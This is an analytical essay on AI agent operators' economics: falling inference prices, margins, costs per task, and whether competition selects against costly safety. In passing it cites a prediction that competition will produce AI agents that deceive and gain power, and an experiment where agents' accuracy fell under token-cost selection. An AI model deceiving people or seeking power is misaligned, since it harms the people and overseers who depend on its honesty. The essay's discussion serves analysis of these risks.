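# Will competition leave AI agent operators with thin margins and select against costly values?

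## The argument and the firms it concerns

An AI agent is a program that uses an AI model to carry out a task in several steps, such as settling a customer's complaint or repairing software, with little human help. An agent operator is a firm that runs such agents for paying customers, whether it trained the model itself or rents one. Operators compete partly on price, and the price of running a model of a given ability has fallen steeply. One argument is that this competition will eliminate operators' profits, and that operators which spend money on safety or honesty will then lose out to those that don't.

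The worry that competition erodes values predates the agent business. Dafoe (2020), in *AI Governance*, extended the fear that developers racing to build advanced AI will cut corners on safety. He argued that intense competition gives decision makers a reason to sacrifice any human value that trades off against competitive performance, a process he called value erosion. He suggested that global economic competition may already have eroded privacy and relative equality. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, made a Darwinian version of the argument and predicted that competitive pressure among corporations and militaries will produce AI agents that deceive others and gain power. Both accounts resemble Malthusian dynamics, in which population growth absorbs every gain in output until each member has only enough to survive. Dafoe cites the economist Robin Hanson's *The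 Age of Em*, which describes machine agents living in that state.

Neither Dafoe nor Hendrycks was writing about the accounts of a firm that answers support tickets. Getting from cheap inference to eroded values takes four claims:

1. Competition pushes operators' prices down to their costs.
2. Operators then have little slack, meaning profit or reserves that would let them bear a cost their rivals avoid and still survive.
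3. Operators that pay for safety, or for other behaviour that costs money, lose share to operators that do not.
4. Repeated over years, this loss of share erodes the values on which agents act.

Any one of these can be false while the others are true. Prices can stay above cost where customers find it hard to leave. *The Inference Bottleneck* (2026), an economic model of AI suppliers, assumes that many business customers depend on a single supplier because they have built their software and stored their data around it, though it allows that routing software may reduce this dependence. An operator with thin margins can still have slack if its investors have given it a lot of cash. Buyers may prefer careful operators, in which case being careful wins them market share at any margin. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) accepts that competition can push firms into risks they would rather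 avoid, but adds that liability, coordination and the benefits of reliable systems can change the outcome. Careless operators could also drive out careful ones without changing how agents behave, if all of them rent the same few models and the developers have already fixed the behaviour in training.

Competition can also reduce safety in a market with high profits. The economists Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn model firms that race to be first to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches or beats people across a wide range of mental work. As more firms enter, each puts a larger share of its resources into speed and a smaller share into safety, according to a summary by the Harris School of Public Policy (2026). The prize for coming first drives that result, so it can happen without a price war. Evidence that operators earn good profits would therefore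 count against the claims about price and slack, but would leave open whether safe firms lose market share.

The claim about erosion over time fits poorly with history. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) lists value erosion among the dangers of advanced AI but acknowledges that competition without coercion has been a major force for human progress. Anyone who expects competition among AI agents to have the opposite effect has to explain what is different about them.

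### The chain behind one complaint

Suppose a shopper writes to an online shop to say that a parcel never came. The shop uses Fin, a customer-service agent from the software company Intercom. Fin reads the message, looks up the order and arranges a replacement.

Several kinds of firm are involved in that exchange. Chip makers such as Nvidia and TSMC design and manufacture the processors. A cloud company such as Amazon Web Services keeps the processors in data centres and rents out time on them. A model developer, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, trains the model. An inference provider, often the developer or the cloud company, runs the trained model and sells its output. The agent operator, here Intercom, writes the agent's instructions, connects it to the shop's order records and sells the finished service. The shop is Intercom's customer, while the shopper pays nothing for the agent and has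 probably never heard of Intercom.

A firm is upstream of the firms it supplies and downstream of the firms it buys from. Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, traced these links among about 9,700 organisations and concluded that they form a network more than a line, because firms often fill several roles and data flows back upstream. An operator's place in this network gives it some say over how its agent behaves. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) points out that public-facing firms depend on model and infrastructure companies but heavily influence how people experience the model, because they add their own instructions and safety settings.

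Inference means running a trained model to produce output. Providers usually meter it in tokens, units of text about as long as a short word or part of one. Fin's reply to the shopper might take up a hundred tokens, while the work behind it takes many more. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says developers now let models use extra computing power on intermediate steps before the final answer, with the largest gains on complex reasoning. The operator pays for those steps too, so its bill depends on how long the agent works as well as on the price of a token.

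Intercom's history shows how quickly a firm can change its place in the chain. Fin's core answering model was first a version of OpenAI's GPT and then Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.0, so Intercom depended on far larger companies for its most important input. By March 2026, according to Intercom's *Announcing Fin Apex*, nearly all of Fin's English-language chats and emails ran on Apex, a model that Intercom had trained. A spokesperson told VentureBeat that the company began with an open-weight model, one whose parameters outsiders can download, and Intercom then trained it further on its own customer-service data. In September Salesforce (2026) completed its purchase of the business, by then renamed Fin. Salesforce now trains the model, runs the agent and sells the customer-records software used alongside it.

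Model developers are moving the other way. OpenAI has begun letting some major customers pay only when its AI completes a task, such as handling a support request, according to The Information's *OpenAI Starts Letting Some Customers Pay Only When the AI Works*. That puts OpenAI in competition with operators who may also buy from it, an arrangement that *The Inference Bottleneck* models.

So the "operators" in the argument include some firms that set their own input prices and others that pay what a rival charges. Competition is much stronger at some points in the chain than at others. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, compares them using the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, which adds up the squares of firms' percentage shares of a market. A monopoly scores 10,000 and ten equal firms score 1,000; United States agencies call a market highly concentrated above 1,800. Akimitsu puts use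 of the leading models near 1,150 and cloud platforms at 1,410. Advanced chip packaging scores 8,100, and the machines that print the most advanced chips score 10,000 because one company makes them all. A low score doesn't prove that firms compete hard on price, but the claim that prices fall to cost looks far more plausible near the shop's end of the chain than near the chip maker's.

### What a margin leaves to spend

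Fin charges $0.99 for each resolution, according to Sher in *Fin AI Agent outcomes*, and counts a resolution when the person asks for no further help after its last answer. At almost two million resolved issues a week, this comes to about $100 million a year, close to the recurring revenue Intercom reported in March.

Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct cost of serving customers, which for an agent includes inference. When Intercom priced its agent, Fin, at 99 cents per resolution, it expected each one to cost $1.21, according to *Outcome Unit Gross Margin Is the Test of Outcome-Based AI Pricing* (Rike and Buchanan, 2026). It lost 22 cents on every sale, a gross margin of about minus 22 per cent. Intercom's chief executive, Eoghan McCabe, says that Fin later reached gross margins typical of software.

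Operating margin is the share of revenue left after all operating costs, including research and training. According to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion and its adjusted operating margin, from which the company excludes certain items, was 11 per cent. That is an adjusted operating profit of roughly $1.8 billion. A thin operating margin can come from a price war or from heavy spending on the next model, and an outsider can't tell which from the percentage alone.

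In the claim that prices fall to cost, "cost" is meant in the economist's sense, which includes the return investors could have earned elsewhere. If investors put $100 million into an operator and could have earned 10 per cent a year on something equally risky, an annual accounting profit of $10 million is an economic profit of zero. In the textbook market, where new firms can enter freely, economic profit tends towards zero in the long run, because above-normal returns attract entrants who undercut the price and below-normal returns drive capital away. A firm with zero economic profit still pays its staff, replaces its equipment and rewards its shareholders.

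But the $10 million isn't spare either. If the operator spends $4 million of it on safety checks that rivals skip, and no customer pays more for them, its investors earn 6 per cent and have a reason to put new money elsewhere. If every operator has to make the same checks, prices rise until the remaining firms earn 10 per cent again. So a careful firm is endangered only by the part of its safety spending that competitors can avoid.

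Slack is whatever lets a firm keep costly values despite competition, and some of it comes from inattentive customers. AI Impacts' *Arguments for AI x-risk from destructive multi-agent dynamics* gives the example of employers who can treat staff well because shoppers don't compare prices very closely. AI tools that compare prices for shoppers could remove that slack.

Investors are another source, currently a large one. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sierra raises $1.75B at a $30B valuation for AI customer service agents*, reports that Sierra, a rival to Fin, is raising $1.75 billion at a $30 billion valuation, with revenue that has just passed $400 million. The new money is about four times that revenue and could pay for many safety checks, whatever Sierra earns on each conversation. But investors paying that price must expect Sierra to earn more than a normal return on the money it has spent, so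 they are betting that the claims about price and slack are wrong, at least for Sierra.

Some owners may also accept less than the market rate of return. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed before selling shares to the public, states that the company must balance investors' financial interests against those of people its conduct affects and against a stated public benefit, the responsible development of advanced AI. It is unclear how much return the company would give up. Mowshowitz, who read the filing closely, thinks it plays down the company's willingness to pay real costs for safety, and notes that Anthropic won't slow the most advanced development on its own. Slack lets a firm afford costly conduct, but the firm still has to choose it.

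### Who pays for care, and who pays for harm

With the missing parcel, Fin could promise a replacement at once or first check the carrier's records to see whether the parcel is really lost. The check uses more tokens and keeps the shopper waiting. The extra tokens and delay are a small alignment tax, which is the added cost or lost performance of a system that behaves as intended compared with one that skips the effort.

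The tax can be zero or negative. Intercom says that Apex invents facts less often than other available models and is also faster and far cheaper, and that one large gaming customer saw its resolution rate rise from 68 to 75 per cent overnight. These are Intercom's figures for its own product, but buyers of support agents can notice accuracy and will pay for it, and here it seems to have come with lower costs. If most of what people want from agents were like this, operators would be unlikely to lose business to rivals by taking care.

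The harder cases involve externalities, which are harms or benefits to outsiders that a transaction's price doesn't reflect. AI Impacts illustrates the trap with pesticides. A grower who chooses a less dangerous but more expensive pesticide may lose sales to one who doesn't, leaving the neighbours no better off. If Fin lies to a shopper, the shop loses a customer and can hire Sierra instead. But if an agent helps someone hack a third company's computers, neither the operator nor its customer necessarily pays for the damage.

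Insurance and lawsuits can shift some of that cost back to the firms responsible. But *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic warned in its filing that a catastrophic AI incident could do more harm than any single insurer, and perhaps the whole industry, could cover. The argument that competition will penalize safety is therefore strongest for catastrophic harms and weak for small ones, such as a botched refund.

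### Firms, models and running agents

Discussions of AI markets often use "selection" for three different things without distinguishing them. Firms are selected when those with higher profits or sales grow at the expense of others, whether or not anyone intends it. Models are selected when developers build on some and drop others, and when operators decide which to rent. Operators can also select among running agents, which are models working with particular instructions and tools, by copying the instructions of those that earn well and switching off the rest.

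A model can be replaced while the company that used it and the company that made it both keep growing. Intercom and Anthropic were both growing when Intercom replaced Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.0 with Apex as Fin's main answering model. A count of surviving companies would not have shown that a different model was now answering shoppers.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) compares training a single model to the development of one organism. It compares the choices developers, consumers and regulators make about which models to use, copy or ban to the forces that decide whether an organism survives and reproduces. The comparison is useful because these people can choose on grounds other than price, as when a regulator bans a profitable model.

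Selection among running agents can occur without any change of firm or model. Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, set twenty agents to work on arithmetic problems, all using the same model and differing only in their written instructions. Agents that ran out of money dropped out, and altered copies of profitable agents' instructions took their place. When wrong answers drew a fine, average accuracy rose from 37 to 94 per cent over 25 rounds. When agents paid for each token they produced and wrong answers cost nothing, accuracy fell from 37 to 10 per cent. Nobody told the agents how the payments worked, so these changes came from the experimenters' rule about which agents stayed in business.

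Arithmetic is very different from honesty, and a real customer would stop paying an agent that got nine in ten sums wrong. What the customer pays for matters a great deal, and Fin's pricing falls somewhere between the experiment's two rules. The shop pays 99 cents when the shopper stops asking for help, which will usually be because the problem with the parcel is solved, but sometimes because the shopper has given up.

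## Why inference prices fall and what that says about margins

The argument's first claim is that competition pushes operators' prices down to their costs. People who find this obvious usually cite the falling price of inference. That phrase can refer to any of three quantities, which can move in opposite directions within months.

OpenAI's 2026 releases are an example. With GPT-5.5, OpenAI doubled the list price of its newest model to $5 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens, according to the blog post *deepseek is back*. In June it announced a smaller model, GPT-5.6 Terra, at half that price and described its performance as competitive with GPT-5.5's, in an announcement quoted by Willison (2026), a programmer who tracks model prices. So the list price of the newest model doubled, and then the price of a fixed level of capability halved. The third quantity, the average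 price customers pay, also depends on which models they choose.

The three matter to different operators. A firm whose agents answer routine support questions can stay at its current level of capability and wait for the price to fall, but one whose customers insist on the best available coding agent has to pay for the newest model.

### The price of a fixed level of capability

The research group Epoch AI measured how fast the price of a given AI capability falls. It used six benchmarks, which are standard tests of abilities such as mathematics and coding, and took each record score set by a new model as a threshold. For each threshold, it went through later models in order of release and kept those that matched the score at a new lowest price. It then fitted a straight line to the logarithm of these prices over time to calculate the factor by which the price falls each year.

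One threshold was GPT-4's score of 33 per cent on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions. In March 2023, reaching it cost $37.50 per million tokens, using GPT-4. By December 2024, a small model called Phi 4 scored 53 per cent at 12 cents per million tokens. On the fitted line for this threshold, the price falls 40-fold a year. Across all benchmarks and thresholds, the yearly fall ranged from 9-fold to 900-fold, with a median of 50-fold.

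The highest rates are the least reliable. They all measure price declines that began after January 2024, and some cover less than a year. The price of matching Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the science questions fell from $6 to 18 cents in under eight months. That 33-fold drop implies an annual rate in the hundreds only if the price keeps falling at the same pace for a full year. Developers may also have trained their models on benchmark material, so a cheap model can match an older one's score without being as useful.

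*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) measures the cost of running a whole test rather than the price per token, so a model that needs more tokens to reach the same score counts as more expensive. Using prices from April 2024 to November 2025, it finds that the cost of reaching a given score fell about 5- to 10-fold a year. The estimate for coding is based on so few models that it is compatible with no fall at all.

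They also tried to separate the causes of falling prices. Anyone can host an open-weight model, so they assumed that hosts charge little more than the cost of computing. On that assumption, falling prices for open-weight models reflect technology, and if prices for other models fall faster, the difference reflects shrinking margins. They then removed the effect of cheaper hardware, using an earlier estimate that the cost of a given amount of computing falls about 30 per cent a year. This table is based on their estimates, and its last three columns multiply to give the first, apart from rounding.

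| Test | Yearly fall in cost | Better algorithms | Cheaper hardware | Shrinking margins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 5.3-fold | 3.2-fold | 1.4-fold | 1.2-fold |
| AIME (mathematics) | 11.7-fold | 3.3-fold | 1.4-fold | 2.5-fold |

The estimates in the margin column are the least reliable. On the science questions, the uncertainty ranges for open-weight models and for all models overlap almost completely, so the true margin effect could be zero. The method would also mistake any fall in margins among the hosts of open-weight models for better algorithms. Epoch AI looked for but found no clear evidence that lower margins explained the price falls it measured, though it did not model the causes.

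Some algorithmic improvements lower the cost of inference by raising the cost of training. A developer can train a small model on a larger one's output, or on far more data than usual, to make it cheap to run for its ability. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites estimates that cutting inference computing tenfold in this way takes ten to a hundred times as much training computing. The saving on inference improves the developer's gross margin, while the extra training cost appears only in its operating margin. A developer could therefore sell cheap tokens at a healthy gross margin and still lose money.

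### Why the top of the range stays expensive

Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, tracked list prices from 2020 to 2026 in three tiers. Prices halved every 1.10 years for economy models, 1.55 years for mid-range models and 3.59 years for flagships. Even economy prices fell by only 47 per cent a year, far less than Epoch AI's 50-fold annual decline. Du's figures do not adjust for quality, and today's economy model is much better than the one it replaced.

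The flagship figure is based on twelve prices, and the fitted trend explains only 3 per cent of their variation. The decline may also look slow partly because Du's flagship tier includes only models that cost more than $5 per million input tokens, so a model that drops below $5 leaves the tier and can't lower its average.

Still, Gundlach and colleagues found something similar without using price tiers. The cost of reaching a given score on the science questions fell 31-fold a year for the highest scores and 1.7-fold for the lowest. Yet the cost of running the record-holding model rose 3- to 18-fold a year, depending on the test. Both can be true because the record holder keeps changing. Developers launch larger models that do more intermediate work, and customers with hard problems pay for them. By the time a cheaper model matches the record, a newer and more expensive one has usually beaten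 it.

Du also points to market power. When OpenAI's reasoning model o1 cost $15 per million input tokens, the Chinese developer DeepSeek released a reasoning model, R1, at 55 cents. Du concludes that o1's price reflected market power, since no firm could profitably charge 55 cents if reasoning were inherently expensive. But this follows only if R1 was as good as o1 and DeepSeek made money on it, and Du had neither company's accounts. DeepSeek's models may have cost less to run, because their design uses only 37 billion of 671 billion parameters for each token.

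### What businesses paid in 2026

Ramp, which handles corporate cards and bills, calculates what American businesses actually pay. In its *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2*, the average price per million tokens falls from $1.15 in March to 68 cents in September, a drop of 41 per cent. Roytburg (2026) reports in *The latest ‘crack in the thesis’ for the trillion-dollar AI boom* that a measure from the data company Silicon Data had also begun to fall by June.

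These averages are well below list prices. Ramp's *AI token cost for businesses* reports that in April customers paid about $1.00 per million tokens for Claude Opus 4.6, which listed at $5 for input and $25 for output. Much of the gap is probably due to caching. Agents reread the same instructions and files at every step, and OpenAI, for example, charges 90 per cent less for input it has recently processed. The average price can therefore fall simply because customers reuse more text.

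It also fell because developers cut prices. OpenAI reduced the price of GPT-5.6 Luna, its cheapest current model, by 80 per cent, and Anthropic announced cuts in August. Roytburg reports that between the start of August and early September, the average price paid to OpenAI fell 38 per cent to 48 cents, and the average paid to Anthropic fell 22 per cent to 90 cents.

Customers were also moving to cheaper models. Frontier models, the most capable ones on sale, fell from 53 per cent of tokens in August to 45 per cent in September. Some firms told Ramp they had made cheaper models the default for their staff, and PYMNTS's *Anthropic Customers Switch to Cheaper Models Ahead of IPO* (2026) covered the same trend among Anthropic's customers. But a shift of this size doesn't lower the average price much. If frontier tokens cost $1.50 and all others 50 cents, moving from 53 to 45 per cent takes the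 average from $1.03 to 95 cents, a fall of about 8 per cent. The frontier share in September was still higher than at the start of July. Price cuts and caching probably lowered the average more than the switch to cheaper models did.

Prices kept falling in the autumn. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*, by Ramp's economist Kharazian (2026), reported on 11 November that the average price had dropped another 21 per cent in a month. Frontier models' share of spending rose slightly in October, from 67.7 to 69.5 per cent, which is hard to reconcile with a rush to cheaper models. According to Willison, OpenAI and Anthropic each launched a new top model in November at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, down from $10 and $50. By then a million input tokens cost 10 cents on OpenAI's newest Luna model, compared with $1 on the Luna model available in June.

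Google was an exception. It launched two Gemini 4 models at $2 and $10 and scheduled both prices to double on 1 December.

*AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* (Phillips, 2026) attributes the year's fall in prices to cheaper open models and a price war between OpenAI and Anthropic. Ramp's figures fit the price war explanation better, since only 3.6 per cent of the businesses on its platform use open models. But open models can hold prices down even if few businesses use them. In September, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, pointed out that Luna had become cheaper than some Chinese open-weight models.

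Ramp's average is a poor guide to what a typical firm pays. Kharazian estimates that 1 per cent of businesses provide 80 per cent of OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue from businesses, and most of that 1 per cent are venture-backed firms in technology, finance and technical services. Their choices dominate any average weighted by tokens.

### From price to margin

Gross margin is price minus unit cost, divided by price. Rearranging gives an identity that holds for any seller:

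price = unit cost / (1 − gross margin)

A price can fall because the unit cost falls, the margin falls, or both. Suppose a developer sells a million tokens for $1.00 and spends 40 cents producing them, a gross margin of 60 per cent. It then cuts the price by 80 per cent, to 20 cents.

If the unit cost has also fallen by 80 per cent, to 8 cents, the margin is still 60 per cent. But gross profit per million tokens drops from 60 cents to 12, so the developer has to sell five times as many tokens to earn what it did before.

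If the unit cost has instead fallen by only 65 per cent, to 14 cents, the old margin would give a price of 35 cents. At a price of 20 cents, the last 15 cents of the price cut come out of the margin, which drops to 30 per cent. Gross profit is 6 cents per million tokens, so the developer needs ten times its old volume to earn the same total. Customers see the same price in both cases.

The effect of OpenAI's July price cut on Luna's margin depends on figures that OpenAI keeps private. OpenAI cut the price by 80 per cent and said that improvements to the code that runs its models had reduced serving costs by 20 per cent, according to a passage quoted by Willison. If that was the only saving, Luna's margin must have fallen sharply. A margin of 90 per cent would have dropped to 60 per cent, and one of 75 per cent to zero. But OpenAI may have made other savings before July that it had not yet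 passed on to customers.

The identity is more informative over several years, because a seller can give up only so much margin. A seller with a gross margin of 90 per cent can cut its price tenfold by giving up all of it. After that, the price can fall further only if costs fall or the seller takes a loss. Du reports a 600-fold fall in price, from $60 for GPT-3 in 2020 to 10 cents for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash in 2025. Even if margins had fallen from 90 per cent to zero, unit costs would still have fallen 60-fold.

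The limit does not show how much of a 41 per cent price fall in six months came from lower costs and how much from lower margins. If we ignore changes in which models customers use, Ramp's figures fit two explanations equally well: the margin stayed at 60 per cent while unit cost fell from 46 cents to 27, or unit cost stayed at 46 cents while the margin fell from 60 per cent to 32.

### What moves the cost of a token

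Most of the direct cost of inference is the processor. For a provider that rents processors, the cost per million tokens is roughly the hourly rent divided by how many million tokens a processor produces in an hour. At $3 an hour and 10 million tokens an hour, a million tokens cost 30 cents.

Most of the causes of falling costs raise the number of tokens a processor produces per hour. Newer processors do more calculations for the same money. Small models need fewer calculations per token, as do models like DeepSeek's that use only some of their parameters at a time. Better code wastes less of the processor's time. An idle processor also costs as much to rent as a busy one, so a provider that handles many requests at once spreads the rent over more tokens.

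Shortages of processors push inference costs up. Phillips reports that the cost of renting processors rose in 2026 while token prices fell, and concludes that the AI industry spends more on providing AI than it can charge, and that the gap is growing. That doesn't follow from the two price trends alone, because the cost of a token also depends on how many tokens a processor produces per hour. If the rent in the example rises from $3 to $4 and output doubles to 20 million tokens, the cost per million tokens falls from 30 cents to 20. If output doesn't change, the cost rises to 40 cents. Also, developers that own their processors or rent them on long contracts don't pay the current market rent.

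A shortage can protect margins. A provider whose processors are all busy gains nothing by undercutting its rivals, because it couldn't serve the extra customers. It can charge whatever price keeps demand within its capacity. But if it rents the processors, their owner may take most of the gain by raising the rent when the contract comes up for renewal.

PitchBook's *Anthropic Is Winning on Value, Not Price* (2026), a note for investors, asserts that the lowest inference prices on the market are below the cost of providing the service and that private lenders are funding the gap. If so, those prices can't last unless costs fall. A firm that sells at a loss is usually betting on good profits later, so a price war fought this way is weak evidence that profits are about to disappear permanently.

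### What prices can show about the first claim

Developers watch one another's prices. OpenAI's and Anthropic's top models matched in price both before and after the November cuts. The cheapest models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all cost 10 cents for input and 50 cents for output, at least for shorter prompts. Close competition would produce this pattern, but so would a few large firms matching each other's prices while staying well above cost. Du estimates that concentration among inference sellers fell from 4,558 to 2,086 on the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index between early 2023 and early 2026. That is still above the 1,800 threshold for high concentration, and Du had to estimate market shares without sales volumes.

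All year, Anthropic's customers have paid nearly twice as much per token as OpenAI's. Kharazian told Roytburg that Anthropic probably has some pricing power, which is shrinking. The gap could also arise because Anthropic's customers use more of its expensive models.

Model developers and inference providers charge all of these prices, but the first claim is about operators. For an operator that rents its model, inference is a cost, so when its price falls, the operator's margin widens until competitors force it to lower its own prices. Intercom's support agent, Fin, went from an expected loss on each resolution to a healthy gross margin, and its price is still 99 cents.

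## What a deployed agent costs to run

An operator that charges for each resolved complaint, as Fin's does, collects payment only when the complaint is resolved but has costs throughout. It buys tokens, or rents processors to generate its own. It also pays for tools such as search services and payment systems, people who check the agent's work, support staff for its business customers, and the sales effort that won those customers. When the agent fails to resolve a complaint, the operator still bears most of these costs and collects nothing.

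### Where the tokens go

Input tokens are the text a model reads: its instructions, the complaint and whatever the agent has looked up. Output tokens are the text it writes, including reasoning tokens, which are intermediate work the shopper never sees. Output usually costs several times as much per token as input.

*The Reasoning Tax* (Wani, Dholakia and Ellison, 2026) found across seven benchmarks that reasoning often accounts for most of a model's cost of answering a single question. Agents are different because they work in steps. The model keeps no memory between calls, so the operator's software has to send it the whole history each time.

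If every step adds 2,000 tokens to that history, the model reads 110,000 input tokens over ten steps and 420,000 over twenty, so doubling the steps nearly quadruples the input. At $1 per million tokens, the two tasks cost 11 and 42 cents before any output. With OpenAI's 90 per cent discount on cached input, they cost about 3 and 8 cents.

In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) had eight models try to repair 500 real software faults, with four attempts per model at each fault. A repair took about 1,200 times as many tokens as a typical chat about code. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the one model whose bill they broke down, rereading cached text was the largest cost at every stage of the work, even though a cached token costs a small fraction of what an output token does.

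The cost was also hard to predict. On the same problem, the most expensive of a model's four runs typically cost about twice as much as the cheapest, and in extreme cases one run used 30 times the tokens of another. Accuracy peaked at middling cost, and the expensive runs often opened and edited the same files repeatedly. When the researchers asked the models to predict their own token use, the estimates were nearly always too low and correlated only weakly or moderately with actual use. An operator that charges a fixed price per task bears all of this variation. It averages out over a million small tasks, but the operator can still lose money on a customer who brings unusually hard work.

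### Cost per success

Dividing by the success rate turns the cost of trying into the cost of succeeding:

cost per success = (cost per attempt + review) / success rate

If half of all attempts succeed, each success takes two attempts on average, and the operator pays for both. The formula assumes that someone reviews every attempt and catches every failure, and that a retry is as likely to work as the first try. The last assumption is optimistic, because a task that has failed once is probably hard. Bai and colleagues also found that models generally used more tokens on problems they all failed than on problems they all solved.

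A model that costs less per attempt can cost more per success once human review is included. Suppose one model costs 5 cents per attempt and succeeds half the time, while another costs 20 cents and succeeds nine times in ten. Without review, the cheaper model costs 10 cents per success and the more expensive one costs 22. If someone paid $30 an hour spends a minute checking each attempt, review adds 50 cents per attempt, and the cost per success rises to $1.10 for the cheaper model and 78 cents for the more expensive one. The more expensive model costs less per success once review costs more than about 14 cents per attempt, or about 17 seconds of that person's time.

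The cost of running an agent still normally includes reviewing its work. In November 2026, Epoch AI tried six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on its own staff's tasks, and none met the standard it expects of an employee, according to *Our latest work*, a list of the group's publications.

Some operators skip review and let errors through, which shifts the cost to whoever the errors harm. *Economic Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) found that, for difficult mathematics questions, the more expensive reasoning models were the better choice once a mistake cost more than 20 cents, which is less than a wrongly refused refund costs a shop.

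A lower list price doesn't guarantee a cheaper attempt. *The Price Reversal Phenomenon* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared eight reasoning models on twelve kinds of task. In 32 per cent of the pairwise comparisons, the model with the lower list price cost more to run. Google's Gemini 3 Flash had a list price 80 per cent lower than GPT-5.4's but cost 38 per cent more to run. Some models reason at much greater length than others, or take up to ten times as many steps. In an earlier version of the study, removing the cost of reasoning tokens eliminated 70 per cent of the reversals. As *The Price of Thinking* (2026) points out, the comparison leaves out success rates, so it doesn't show how often the model with the lower list price costs more per success.

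The same model can also cost several times more depending on how much effort it puts into a task, which developers now let customers choose. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (Sun, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) looked at software tasks that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol solved at every effort level, so extra effort could gain nothing. The average cost still rose from 27 cents at low effort to $1.24 at the highest. Nearly half of the increase was for input, because the agent went from about 15 calls per task to 28 and reread its history each time. Turning reasoning off didn't reliably save money. On one set of tasks, GPT-5.6 Luna without reasoning took four times as many calls as it did at low effort and cost more than four times as much.

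Sun and colleagues found that it was better to start at the lowest effort and raise it only after a failure. This policy solved at least as many tasks as always using the highest effort, and it cost less for most of the proprietary models. It requires a reliable way to detect failure. A coding benchmark has one built in, but a support agent may not find out that it failed until the shopper writes again.

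### Rising bills and the price of long tasks

An operator's token bill is the number of tasks, times attempts per task, times tokens per attempt, times the price of a token. Only the price has been falling steeply. A 70 per cent rise in tokens per task would cancel the 41 per cent fall in Ramp's average price between March and September 2026. Raising the effort setting or moving from a chatbot to an agent can each cause a rise that large on its own. Lower prices also make it worthwhile to give agents jobs that used to cost too much, so some of the growth in use results from the falling price.

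The philosopher Toby Ord, in *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), argued that this burden comes from the way developers now improve their models, which relies heavily on rewarding successful attempts (reinforcement learning). In his analysis, most of the resulting gain comes from letting the model make good use of much longer reasoning, about 30 times longer in one example. A developer can spread the one-time cost of training over all its customers, but it pays for longer reasoning on every use, so Ord concluded that serving more customers doesn't spread out this cost.

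Two months later, Ord's *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* estimated what agents cost per hour of human work. It used a chart from METR, a research group that measures the longest tasks agents can complete by how long those tasks take people. For each model, Ord divided the cost of tasks it completed with a 50% success rate by the hours a person would need. At the task lengths where each model was cheapest per hour, the cost ranged from 40 cents an hour for Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 to $40 for OpenAI's o3. On tasks of an hour and a half, near the limit of its ability, o3 cost $350 an hour, compared with about $120 for a human engineer. Models that could do longer tasks also tended to cost more per hour, which Ord called moderate evidence that hourly costs were rising exponentially.

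He acknowledged that the sample was small and that METR seems to have estimated the prices of OpenAI's models from those of the older o1, which may have made them look several times too expensive. The hourly figures may also be too high because the chart plots ability against the budget for each task. That budget has to cover the longest tasks a model completes, so it exceeds what the model spends on a typical one.

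Jean-Stanislas Denain replied in Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), mainly to Ord's earlier essay. He agreed that models often need long, expensive reasoning to do something for the first time. But every model in Ord's cost comparison was among the best available when it came out, so the comparison could not show how quickly a given task becomes cheaper afterwards. Denain estimated that the cost of a given task falls very roughly 5- to 10-fold a year. Scoring about 27 per cent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, took 43 million output tokens with o4-mini in April 2025 and 5 million with GPT-5.2 that December. GPT-5.2's tokens were more expensive, so the cost fell about threefold in eight months. At 10-fold a year, the top of Denain's range, a job that costs $50,000 when an agent can first do it would cost $500 two years later.

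Denain had his own doubts. Models below a certain size may be unable to act as capable agents however well developers train them, and small models that learn from larger ones do better on benchmarks than in ordinary use.

Ord and Denain are mostly describing different customers. Ord's costs apply when customers always want the hardest task that any agent can do, while Denain's apply when they want the same task from one year to the next. A support agent is much closer to Denain's case. Finding a missing parcel doesn't get harder each year, so the cost of doing it should keep falling unless the operator buys more reasoning than the job needs.

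For long tasks, failure may matter more than the price of tokens. *Agent economics*, a rough model that uses Ord's work on reliability, assumes that an agent's chance of success halves with each further stretch of work. If each stretch costs $1, a task three stretches long costs $3 to attempt and succeeds one time in eight, so each success costs $24. A person's cost would only triple between one stretch and three. *Agent economics* concludes that greater reliability would extend the range of tasks worth giving to an agent, but that cheaper tokens barely would. This assumes that nobody checks the work until the end. If someone can check each stretch and repeat only the failed ones, each stretch takes two attempts on average, and the whole task costs $6 plus the cost of six checks.

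### Where safety spending enters

A developer pays for some safety work once per model, when it trains the model to behave well and evaluates it before release. Ordinary testing is cheap at this scale. Wani and colleagues cite a cost of more than $2,700 to run one reasoning model through standard benchmarks. Monitoring a powerful model during development costs far more. In August 2026 OpenAI expanded its monitoring of all use of its Astra model, and of training runs and evaluations in which its stronger models use tools. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports the cost as roughly 20 per cent of the inference computing that OpenAI monitors. OpenAI said this was an internal research cost that customers would not pay, but it didn't say how much of its computing it monitors.

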